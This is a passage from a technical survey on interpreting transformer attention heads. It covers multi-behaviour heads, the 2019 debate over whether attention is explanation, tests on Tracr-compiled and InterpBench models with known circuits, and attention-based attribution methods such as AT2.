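Luger and colleagues found that, on a broad range of text, one of these heads also does two other things. The tokenizer splits each year from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second token to the first. It also links the parts of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

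A head that acts on three kinds of token pair may have fewer than three behaviours, because different tokens can produce similar vectors inside it. To check, the researchers collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, to each set. Years, split words and line breaks formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs.

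The clusters support the idea of three behaviours but don't prove it, because PCA ranks directions by variance, not by their effect on attention. If a head's keys are $(10, 1)$ and $(-10, 1)$ and its queries are all $(0, 5)$, PCA shows two clusters of keys far apart, yet every key gets a score of 5. PCA can also hide a real difference. If, with the same queries, the first coordinate of the keys varies widely at random and the second is either 1 or −1, the main direction shows a single cloud, although the scores are 5 and −5.

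Luger and colleagues therefore use PCA only to suggest hypotheses. They propose a more direct test for future work, which is to construct three heads that each perform one behaviour and check whether the three together reproduce the original head's output.

A clear behaviour can have limits that are easy to miss. In individual examples, the head seemed to link "1" to any three-digit ending. But when the researchers varied the year in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

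Ablation results are also harder to interpret when a head has several behaviours. Zeroing this head's output removes all three, so a rise in errors on a text full of dates and line breaks could have several causes. A knockout that blocks only attention between line breaks would leave the other two behaviours in place.

### Narrow prompts and ordinary text

A head in the middle layers attends mostly between names of places and people, often in unexpected ways. For example, it attended from "Madrid" more to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, than to Modrić, who did. To test whether the head picks out things that don't belong, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. A random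 ranking would put the foreign city first about 20% of the time.

The head's queries and keys explain this result. After subtracting the averages over countries and cities, the researchers found that a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's query and key matrices reverse its sign. A country's own cities therefore get lower attention scores than foreign ones.

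The same head was much harder to understand on ordinary text. Some of the examples with strong attention had nothing to do with places, and others linked places from the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues conclude that they have found part of what the head does with places. The 98% result is reliable evidence about sentences of that form, but it doesn't show how much of the head's attention on ordinary text follows the same rule.

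The answer-selection head also got its name from a narrow prompt. Kamath and colleagues asked the model a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. They described the model's activations in terms of features, which are directions in the residual stream that a separately trained network associates with recognisable properties of the text. The head attended to the right option largely because that option carried a "correct answer" feature. The researchers tested this by weakening the feature on the right option, adding it to a wrong one and recording how the model's answer changed.

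Luger and colleagues found no multiple-choice questions among the texts on which this head was most active. The head also worked in sentiment classification and in dialogue between two speakers. In each case it seemed to find content that the model had marked as relevant and was about to repeat, and then copied it. The features involved differed between kinds of text and were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together.

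This time PCA showed one continuous cloud. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has a single, more general function, but they had examined only a handful of examples and had no description precise enough to test on the rest. A good description would predict where the head attends in text they hadn't used to write it, including text where the head is only weakly active.

The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* also questions how far the original explanation extends, arguing that models can't rely only on a feature that marks the correct option because such a feature isn't available in every format. If a prompt lists the options before the question, for example, a causal model processes each option before it reaches the information needed to judge it. The post reports that models seem to use a similar mechanism whether or not such a feature could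 work.

### What a position contains

The head that picks out foreign cities also clearly attended to a position for a reason unrelated to the token there. In a text about a trip to Zambia, it put 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". A plot of this attention would suggest that the head was malfunctioning or had used "a" as a sink.

Luger and colleagues found that the largest contribution to the attention score came from an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The text had already mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. A head in an earlier layer attended from "a" to that name and wrote Zambian features into the residual stream at "a". The later head then responded to a mismatch between two countries, much as it had in the constructed sentences.

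In a test of this, replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Attention was 0.10 with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, and the median was 0.27 with the other 51 African countries. These results support the idea that a match with Zambia suppresses the attention. They also show that a mismatch alone doesn't explain a weight as high as 0.87, because most other countries produced much lower weights.

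The replacements changed the attending token but left the information at "a" the same. One could test the rest of the explanation by blocking the earlier head's attention from "a" to "Chikumbuso". If that head supplied the Zambian information, the later head's attention from "Ivory" to "a" should fall. Replacing the charity's name with one from another country would be a simpler test, but it would also change other parts of the calculation.

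Researchers can also look for such connections in the weights. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measure how much the set of directions that one head can write overlaps with the set that a later head's keys can read. If $P$ and $P'$ are the projections onto these two sets, the overlap is

$$\mathrm{PK} = \mathrm{tr}(PP') = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i,$$

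where $m$ is the head size and the $\theta_i$ are the angles between the two sets. The result runs from 0 for no overlap to $m$ for identical sets. In GPT-2 small, with heads of size 64 and a stream of width 768, two random sets would have an average overlap of $64^2/768 \approx 5.3$.

The measure gave high scores to connections from previous-token heads to induction heads, two kinds of head known to work together. It doesn't depend on a choice of prompts, so it can help identify earlier heads to investigate. But a large overlap shows only that one head could pass information to another. Researchers still need an intervention to show that it does so on a particular text.

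### Competition within a row

An attention weight depends on every score in its row. If a head gives token B a score of 4.5, whose exponential is about 90, and the exponentials for all the other tokens add up to 10, B receives 0.9 of the attention. If the text also contains a token A with a score of 9.2, whose exponential is about 9,900, the total rises to about 10,000 and B's weight falls to 0.009, even though B's score hasn't changed. The head in effect attends to A if A is present and to B otherwise.

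Luger and colleagues don't know how often heads use this kind of rule, because they studied one pair of tokens at a time. Kamath and colleagues note the same limitation in their method, which explains individual scores but doesn't automatically show which other positions affected the outcome.

The following form of the softmax shows what a change in one weight can and can't tell us:

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1-\alpha_{ij}} = s_{ij} - \ln\sum_{n \ne j} e^{s_{in}}.$$

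For the "a" in the Zambian text, the left side falls from 1.90 with Ivory Coast to −2.44 with Zambia. The score for "a" fell by 4.3 relative to the other scores in the row, but the weights alone don't show whether that score fell or others rose. Recording the scores before the softmax would show how each one changed. For any two tokens, the logarithm of the ratio of their weights equals the difference between their scores and doesn't depend on the other tokens.

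The same connection can also mean opposite things in different heads. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 whether a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they didn't. Changing the colour feature from yellow to red at the attending position reduced attention in the first group, increased it in the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An average over these heads could stay almost constant while the two groups changed in opposite directions.

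### Behaviour spread over several heads

The line-breaking study shows how heads can divide a calculation. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model detects the end of a line using several heads that attend to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Each responds most strongly at a different distance from the limit. One of these heads gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, so it alone can't distinguish the two cases, but the combined output of three heads can.

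Other heads count the characters already on the line. Each attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens and then spreads its attention over recent ones. While a head attends to the line break, it writes an estimate of the character count, which is that number of tokens multiplied by an average of about four characters per token. A head that switches after eight tokens would therefore write about 32 characters. The attention on the line break thus carries information about how far along the line the model is, although someone who saw only the attention pattern might take the line break for an idle sink.

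Gurnee and colleagues used trained probes to read the count from the heads' outputs. Five heads in the first layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.93, and 11 heads across the first two layers gave 0.97. The later heads refine the first estimate, so ranking the heads separately would miss part of how they work.

These heads are still fairly easy to understand one at a time. A behaviour that appears only when several heads are considered together would be harder to understand. Luger and colleagues suspect that such behaviours exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

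Interventions also suggest that heads often need to be analyzed in groups. To study how the model completed "Aunt" with "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier, Kamath and colleagues had to alter the attention scores of roughly 3–10% of all heads. They needed fewer than half as many when they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, evidently because those heads could no longer compensate.

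### The dispute over attention as explanation

The problems of context and competing explanations were already central to the dispute that began in 2019. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should give different predictions. They tested both ideas mainly on BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks that process a text in both directions and produce a vector $h_t$ for each word. A single attention layer then averages these vectors, and a final layer makes the prediction:

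$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big).$$

Jain and Wallace tested models on text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. With a recurrent network on film reviews, the rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was 0.37, and the correlation between attention weights and the effect of deleting each word was about 0.30. With a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent network gave lower correlations because it mixes information from the whole text into each vector before the attention layer uses it.

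They also altered the attention weights while keeping the vectors fixed. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste". Moving the attention to "was" left the prediction at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but hardly changed the output, and found them for many other texts. Medical records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them were decisive.

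Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They removed some of these vectors in trained text classifiers and rescaled the remaining weights, as in an attention knockout. In recurrent models that attended to whole sentences, removing the highest-weighted sentence left the decision unchanged for 86–91% of documents, depending on the dataset. This result alone could mean that several sentences supported the same answer.

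A second test therefore removed items in order until the decision changed. Removing them by attention weight often took fewer removals than removing them at random, but ranking them by gradients usually took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the documents. Attention was a noisy guide to importance, and it worked best in models without such mixing, where each vector represented only its own word. In those models, it did about as well as gradients or better.

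*Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), a reply to Jain and Wallace, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each example. Finding another set that gives the same answer doesn't show that the model's own weights are meaningless. The reply also pointed out that such alternatives are easy to find for a binary classifier. The average film review had 179 tokens, which the classifier reduced to one number. By the count used earlier for a single head, the weights can change in 177 directions without changing that number.

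In the first of four experiments on recurrent networks for binary classification, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained models that had to attend equally to every word. On two news datasets these models did almost as well as ordinary ones, so the researchers considered those datasets unsuitable for the debate. On diabetes records, uniform attention lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.775 to 0.706.

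They then trained ordinary models from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies with the starting point alone. It varied a lot for records without diabetes, which made the alternatives found by Jain and Wallace less striking. It was much more stable for short film reviews.

Next they trained whole models to match the originals' predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, although the weights couldn't differ as much as when chosen separately for each text. Finally, they gave several sets of weights to a simple network that processed each word without context. The table shows its F1 scores.

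| Attention weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, so they contained useful information about which words mattered. The alternative weights did much worse on three of them. These results are evidence against calling attention arbitrary, but they don't show that the original model reached its decision because of the words with the highest weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, from a faithful one, which describes how the model made its prediction. They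 acknowledge that their results should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the one faithful explanation.

### How far the dispute applies to language models

None of these three papers tested a transformer language model. Their classifiers had one attention layer just before the output, so changing its weights changed the only route from the word vectors to the prediction. A language model has hundreds of heads in many layers. If shuffling one head's attention changes little, that is weaker evidence than it was in the classifiers, because other heads may compensate. Serrano and Smith also warned that a change in the top choice would be too coarse a measure when a model chooses from a whole vocabulary.

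The type of task also matters. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that fixing attention to be even had little effect on text classification, and argued that conclusions from such models may not extend to tasks such as translation. But the concern about context applies strongly to language models, as the Zambian "a" shows.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2. At the highest setting, average attention to these tokens from five positions away rose by 16–24%. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or the smaller Llama model, and effects in OPT roughly cancelled out. The larger Llama model seemed to get worse, but they tested it with only two random seeds. They conclude that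 these tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, not the amount of attention they receive.

That conclusion is broader than the test supports. The experiment changed every head in the same way, so the change could have helped some heads and harmed others. The researchers measured the effect on predictions at longer distances, but didn't measure how much attention had changed there. The rise they did measure is surprisingly small, since adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by about 7.4. The result shows that increasing attention to a kind of token needn't make its information more useful, but not that the model's original attention weights were unimportant.

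*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to find out which input words mattered, when saliency methods exist for that purpose. Attention weights are still useful for finding out where a particular head gets its information.

Saliency methods aren't necessarily more faithful than attention. *ICE* (2026) compared attention and gradient rankings on seven language models, counting a win rate below 50% as misleading. In tests that deleted words from English text, 18 of 56 combinations of model, dataset and method fell below 50%, and most of those used gradients. Attention had a win rate of 86.4% for a Llama 3.2 model on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, but 44.0% for GPT-2 on long film reviews.

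## Testing measurements on models whose algorithm is known

The dispute over attention was hard to settle because nobody knew which words the classifiers relied on. Researchers have since built tests with a known answer, either by planting informative words in the data or by constructing the model from a program.

### Planting the informative words

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, planted words in the training data of a recurrent network with a single attention layer, much like the classifiers in the 2019 papers. They gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in the positive reviews and to "a" in the negative ones, so only the articles could predict a review's label. If each label keeps its original value with probability $r$ and flips otherwise, a classifier that ignores the planted words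 has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% for random labels. The trained network reached over 97%, so it must have used the articles.

Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than an even spread would give them. Over 11 training runs, their share of the attention averaged 10.3%. In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. These received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points across runs, even though every run was over 97% accurate.

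As in the 2019 classifiers, the vector for a neighbouring word could also carry information about an article. The experiment therefore shows that attention was a poor guide to the informative words, but it does not show which vectors the network used. It was part of the debate about recurrent classifiers and gives no error rate for transformers.

### From a program to attention weights

Planting words doesn't reveal what calculation the model performs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler, also called Tracr, that turns a program into a transformer that carries it out, so the calculation is known in advance. The programs are written in RASP, a small language that Weiss and colleagues designed in 2021 to describe transformer computations.

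Each variable in the program gets its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of all other variables and reserved for it in every layer. A variable with a few possible values, such as the current token, has one direction per value. A numerical variable has a single direction, and the variable's value is the distance along that direction. Operations that act on one position at a time become MLPs, many of which work as lookup tables.

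Two instructions move information between positions. The first, `select`, compares a variable at one position with a variable at another and marks each pair as selected or not. Tracr turns this comparison into the query-key part of a head. The second, `aggregate`, averages a variable over the selected positions. Tracr turns it into the output-value part, which reads the variable's direction and writes the average to a new direction.

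Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 so that the softmax behaves like a selection. Selected tokens then have a score of 100 and all others 0. If the rule selects $k$ tokens, each gets a weight of almost exactly $1/k$. A rule may select nothing, but the softmax weights must still sum to 1, so Tracr requires a start token and gives it a score of 50. The start token receives all the attention when the rule selects nothing and practically none otherwise, much like an attention sink.

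### A test from start to finish

One of Tracr's example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", including the current one:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model has a residual stream of width 14. Twelve dimensions hold the input, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The program needs only one MLP followed by one attention block, but every layer must have its attention block before its MLP, so the model has two layers. The first MLP writes a 1 in the `is_x` direction wherever the token is "x", and the second attention block averages these values. The first attention block and the second MLP do nothing.

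For the input x, a, c, x, the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. At position 4, the rule selects all four tokens, and each gets a weight of 0.25. The start token's weight is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. The head's output is $0.25 \times (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 0.5$.

The entropy of this row is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, the maximum for four tokens. If we took low entropy as a sign of importance, we would classify this head as unimportant, yet without it the model outputs 0 at every position. The normalised entropy also depends on whether we count the start token as visible. Counting it raises the maximum to $\ln 5 = 1.61$ and lowers the normalised entropy from 1 to 0.86.

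The idle head's attention looks very similar. If all its matrices are zero, all its scores are 0, so it spreads its attention evenly over the five visible tokens. Ranking the heads by low entropy would put the working head first, with 1.39 against 1.61, but only because the idle head also attends to the start token. Recording the heads' outputs is a better way to tell them apart, because the idle head's output is zero.

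The program also gives a known answer for each token. The table shows what four measurements find at position 4.

| Token | Attention weight | Contribution weight | Output after zeroing its value | Output after blocking attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| a | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| c | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| x | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The attention weights correctly identify the tokens that `select` chose, and the contribution weights identify the tokens that add to the count of x's. Neither set of weights describes the whole calculation. The "a" contributes nothing to the output vector, but it is one of the four tokens counted in the denominator, so blocking attention to it raises the answer from 1/2 to 2/3.

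Testing a measurement on Tracr's sorting program would reveal other mistakes. The program's first head counts the tokens that meet a condition by attending equally to those tokens and the start token. If $w$ tokens meet the condition, the start token's weight is $1/(1+w)$, or 0.25 for three tokens. The head outputs this number, and the following MLP converts it back to $w$. A researcher who dismissed attention to the start token as an idle sink would discard the result of the calculation. The second head moves each token to its sorted place by attending to a single token, so its entropy is close to 0. High entropy is therefore no better than low entropy as a general sign of importance.

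### Labelling the parts and scoring a reading

To score a measurement, a researcher first labels every head as used or unused by the program. A finer test labels the edges, which are the connections through which one component's output reaches another component's input. In the model that finds the fraction of x's, the possible sources and destinations are the token embedding, the position embedding, two heads, two MLPs and the final output. These allow 20 edges, of which the program uses four:

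- from the token embedding to the first MLP, which detects "x"
- from the first MLP to the second head, which averages the result
- from the position embedding to the second head, which needs positions to select earlier tokens
- from the second head to the output.

The weights also contain an edge that lets the second head detect the start token. This edge has no effect on ordinary tokens here because the rule always selects at least the current token, so whoever writes the labels has to specify whether the edge counts.

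A common score is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|T|\,|F|} \sum_{t \in T} \sum_{f \in F} \Big( \mathbf{1}[r_t > r_f] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[r_t = r_f] \Big).$$

$T$ and $F$ are the sets of true and false edges, and $r$ is the reading. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an uninformative one about 0.5. The score doesn't depend on a threshold for how large a reading must be to count.

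Suppose the reading is the effect of replacing an edge's value with its value on another prompt of the same length. The position embedding is the same on both prompts, so patching the edge from positions to the second head changes nothing. Patching any of the other three true edges has an effect, and patching any of the 16 false edges has none. The score is $(3 \times 16 + 16 \times \tfrac12)/64 = 0.875$, because the method misses an edge that the program needs. Zeroing the position input instead would make the head attend only to the start token, and the output would fall to 0.

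This may help explain a result in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). Its method, ACDC, uses only forward passes to look for a circuit, the set of components and edges that carry out a task. ACDC works from the output back to the input, replacing the value carried by one edge at a time, and permanently removes an edge if the replacement changes the model's predictions by less than a threshold. On two Tracr models, ACDC did poorly when the replacement values came from other prompts, but when they were zeros it recovered the circuit perfectly at any threshold above zero.

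### Larger test sets

Testing on many programs reduces the risk that a single one favours the wrong method by accident. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) supplies 121 programs with compiled weights in a format that TransformerLens can load. Each program is the known algorithm against which measurements on its compiled model can be checked. A version of GPT-4 wrote 49 of the programs, and people wrote the rest. Most use 3 to 10 RASP functions, but the longest uses 43. The researchers checked each compiled model by comparing its outputs with the expected ones on 1,000 inputs. They scored language models on writing RASP but didn't score any interpretability methods.

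Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained transformers to carry out known algorithms. Of their 86 models, 85 follow Tracr programs, including the one that computes the fraction of x's. The other model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. Many of the models have unused heads, so they can be used to test whether a measurement correctly identifies a head as unused.

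Training a model on correct answers alone wouldn't guarantee that it used the planned algorithm, so the researchers also copied activations between prompts during training. When they replaced the value of a planned component, the new model's output had to change as the original program's would. When they replaced the value of any other component, the output had to stay the same. An earlier training method lacked this second requirement, and its models had components outside the plan that still affected the answer.

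The evaluation on 16 of these models used AUROC to score how well each method recovered the planned edges. ACDC was the only method tested that used forward passes alone. It did significantly better than subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the model's components, and edge attribution patching, which estimates each edge's effect from a gradient. A randomly chosen ACDC score had about a 74% chance of beating one from the component-level version of subnetwork probing. ACDC did not differ significantly from a more careful method that averages gradients over several steps. However, the training may have favoured ACDC. The models had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained them until they followed the planned algorithm perfectly on held-out data.

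The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark combines a planned circuit with ordinary models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a six-layer model with four heads per layer on the task with two names, using the InterpBench method, and scored edges by AUROC. For ordinary models they had no true circuit, so they measured how well the edges that each method ranked highest reproduced the model's behaviour when all other edges took values from a different prompt:

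$$f = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{empty}}}.$$

The metric $m$ is the difference between the logits of two answers, and the "empty" model has every edge replaced. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −2 for the empty one and 2.5 for the circuit, then $f = 4.5/6 = 0.75$. The researchers computed $f$ for circuits of many sizes and used the area between the resulting curve and 1 as a distance, where 0 is best. The table shows results on the names task.

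| Method | Uses gradients | AUROC, planned circuit | Distance, GPT-2 small | Distance, Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | no | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Exact edge patching | no | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Best gradient method on the planned circuit | yes | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Random scores | no | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Information flow routes needs only recorded activations. It compares each component's output with the next component's input, using the same distance formula as ALTI. Exact patching runs the model again for each edge. On GPT-2, exact patching had the best distance of all the methods tested, and information flow routes did much worse. On the planned circuit, information flow routes did better than exact patching, which did worse than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because exact patching takes so long to run that they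 had to use fewer examples. Exact patching also tests edges one at a time, so it can misjudge edges that matter together.

The disagreement limits what we can conclude from either score. A small distance means that the chosen edges reproduce the behaviour, but another set might do so equally well. We can conclude from a high AUROC only that the method found the planned edges in one small model.

A separate part of the benchmark tests whether a chosen vector holds a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. It scores methods against a proposed algorithm that ordinary models may not follow. Most of the methods require training, but copying the whole vector from another prompt does not. In Gemma 2 on easy science questions, copying gave the predicted answer in 43% of tests on average across layers, compared with 76% for a trained method. At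 its best layer, copying reached 74%. The whole vector also contains other information, so copying it can change more than the variable of interest.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports eight further methods for finding circuits. Some improved on the earlier distances for ordinary models, but none has a score on the planned circuit.

Two projects extend InterpBench. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds models and tasks so that a system trained to find circuits in some models can be tested on others, with 25 cases for cross-validation and 16 held out. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) labels the roles of 163 components in 84 circuits. An AI agent receives a circuit and has to explain what each component does. This task is closer to what researchers want from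 an attention reading, since finding a head that averages is only a first step towards knowing that it averages.

### Negative controls

A measurement should also not detect structure that a model doesn't have. Conmy and colleagues ran their circuit-finding methods on a trained model that could do an induction task and on a version with reset weights. All the methods reproduced the original predictions much better on the trained model. But subnetwork probing and a method that ranks heads by gradients also had some success on the reset model, which suggests they are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

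A model with random weights shows what attention readings the formula and the causal mask produce without training. If the weights are small, the scores are close to 0 and every head attends almost evenly. Attention rollout would still favour the first token, as in the earlier three-token example, so the same result from a trained model would not be evidence that training made that token important.

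If the random weights are large, the attention scores vary widely and heads attend mostly to arbitrary tokens, so attention entropy can be low without any training. A fairer control shuffles the entries within each trained matrix, which keeps their values but destroys their arrangement.

Random readings also need several draws. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, random scores on the planned circuit averaged 0.44 over three draws, but their expected value is 0.5. A method that scored 0.56 would be just as far from 0.5 as this random average.

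### How far the results carry over to trained models

The main objection to compiled models is that they are much cleaner than trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and no two variables share a direction. Their heads either select a token or ignore it, while trained heads often give many tokens different amounts of attention. Tracr also leaves out normalisation, and its programs produce definite answers instead of probabilities for the next token. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on a compiled model as a minimum requirement.

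Tracr also aligns its variables with the coordinate axes, which can change the result of a measurement. Suppose one component writes $(2, 0)$ to the stream and another writes $(0, 1)$. The distance formula used in ALTI and information flow routes gives them shares of 2/3 and 1/3. If we rotate the whole stream by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to match, the model computes the same outputs, but the shares become 1 and 0 because the formula sums absolute coordinates. Contribution weights stay at 0.8 and 0.2, and attention weights don't change. Lindner and colleagues mention rotation as an easy way to make compiled models less transparent, and it can also be used to test whether a measurement depends on the choice of axes.

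They also tried to make compiled models more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate too, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's was only about 0.8. It seems to have stored each token's target position as a single number instead of a separate direction for each position. A compressed model could therefore give correct answers without following the original program in detail.

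The InterpBench training method controls the algorithm more closely. In the model for the fraction of x's, the weights in the first MLP's output matrix were distributed much like those in an ordinary trained model. Gupta and colleagues also removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured accuracy. The results for ordinary models correlated more strongly with those for InterpBench models than with those for Tracr models.

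Even so, the planned circuit is true only in a limited sense. The training ensures that replacing an unplanned component's values with those from another prompt doesn't change the answer, but the component can still supply a constant that the model needs. Zeroing such components affects the output, while replacing their values with their average doesn't. Zero ablation, which gave ACDC perfect results on two Tracr models, would therefore give misleading ones here. The models are also very small, and each performs only one task, so they can't be used to test whether a measurement works on a head that has several jobs.

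Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also work on compiled ones. ACDC's results count against a strict version of this claim. With replacements from other prompts, it did well on some circuits that people had found in trained language models but poorly on the compiled Tracr models. A failure on a compiled model is most informative when its cause could also exist in a trained one. The entropy rule fails because averaging over many tokens is a useful operation, which a trained head could also learn.

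*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reports no known established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for an ordinary model. Researchers can instead compare a measurement with circuits worked out by hand, such as the 1,041-edge circuit for the names task in GPT-2 small. Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and leave out more important ones, so a method that disagrees with one of them may be right.

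## Testing measurements against ablation results and labelled outcomes

Researchers can test attention measurements from an ordinary trained model by what they predict, since the model comes with no program to compare them with. Recording attention takes one forward pass, while measuring the effect of removing each sentence of a long prompt takes one pass per sentence. If the attention measurements predict these effects, they can replace most of the ablations. A weaker test is whether they predict a label, such as whether a prompt contains an attack.

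### Grading a reading by measured effects

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, use two such grades. They divide a prompt $X$ into sources, which can be sentences or single tokens, and give each source a score for its influence on the model's response $Y$. The first grade, the top-$k$ drop, measures the damage from removing the $k$ highest-scoring sources:

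$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k).$$

A large drop means the response depended on the sources the method ranked highest. It doesn't test the rest of the ranking, so the experiments on contribution weights also removed the lowest-ranked tokens.

The second grade is the linear datamodeling score. The researcher removes many random sets of sources, one set at a time. After each removal, the researcher adds up the scores of the remaining sources and measures the probability that the model assigns to the original response. The grade is the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities.

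Removing random sets of sentences can reveal sources that removing one sentence at a time would miss. Suppose sentences A and B of a prompt both state the answer, and sentence C is irrelevant. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 if it can see A or B, and 0.1 otherwise. Removing only A or only B changes nothing. If the researcher instead keeps each sentence with a probability of 1/2, keeping A raises the average probability of the right answer by 0.4, because B is missing half the time. The same is true of B. But if the researcher scores the sentences 0.4, 0.4 and 0 and adds up the scores of those kept, the sums have a rank correlation of only 0.82 with the model's probabilities over the eight possible sets. This is because the sum is higher when both A and B are kept than when only one is, while the model's probability is the same.

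The grade also depends on how the researcher removes a source. For a single head, blocking attention to token $j$ changes the output by $\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}(o - \tilde v_j)$, while zeroing the token's value changes it by $-\alpha_j \tilde v_j$. The table gives the length of each change in the three-token example.

| Token | Attention weight | Change after blocking | Change after zeroing the value |
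|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 1.32 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The attention weights have a rank correlation of 1 with the effects of blocking but only 0.5 with the effects of zeroing. Weight times length predicts the last column perfectly, but only because it is the same calculation. A high score can therefore mean that a measurement resembles the ablation more than the model's normal behaviour. For example, if blocking a sink does damage mainly by sending its attention elsewhere, a measurement that ranks the sink first scores well for predicting that damage. A measurement that correctly ranks a source highly can also score worse because other components compensate when the source is removed.

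### Learning which heads predict removals

Averaging attention over all heads predicts the effect of removing text fairly well in some models and badly in others. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient $\theta_h$. The score of source $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \sum_h \theta_h A_{ih},$$

where $A_{ih}$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the response. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so the method fits 1,024 numbers.

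To fit the coefficients, the researchers ran each of 2,000 examples 32 times with a random half of the tokens removed. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores correlated as well as possible with the log-odds of the original response. This took about 64,000 forward passes for each model. The language model stays frozen and needs no backward pass, but fitting the coefficients is still a form of training outside the model, as with a trained probe.

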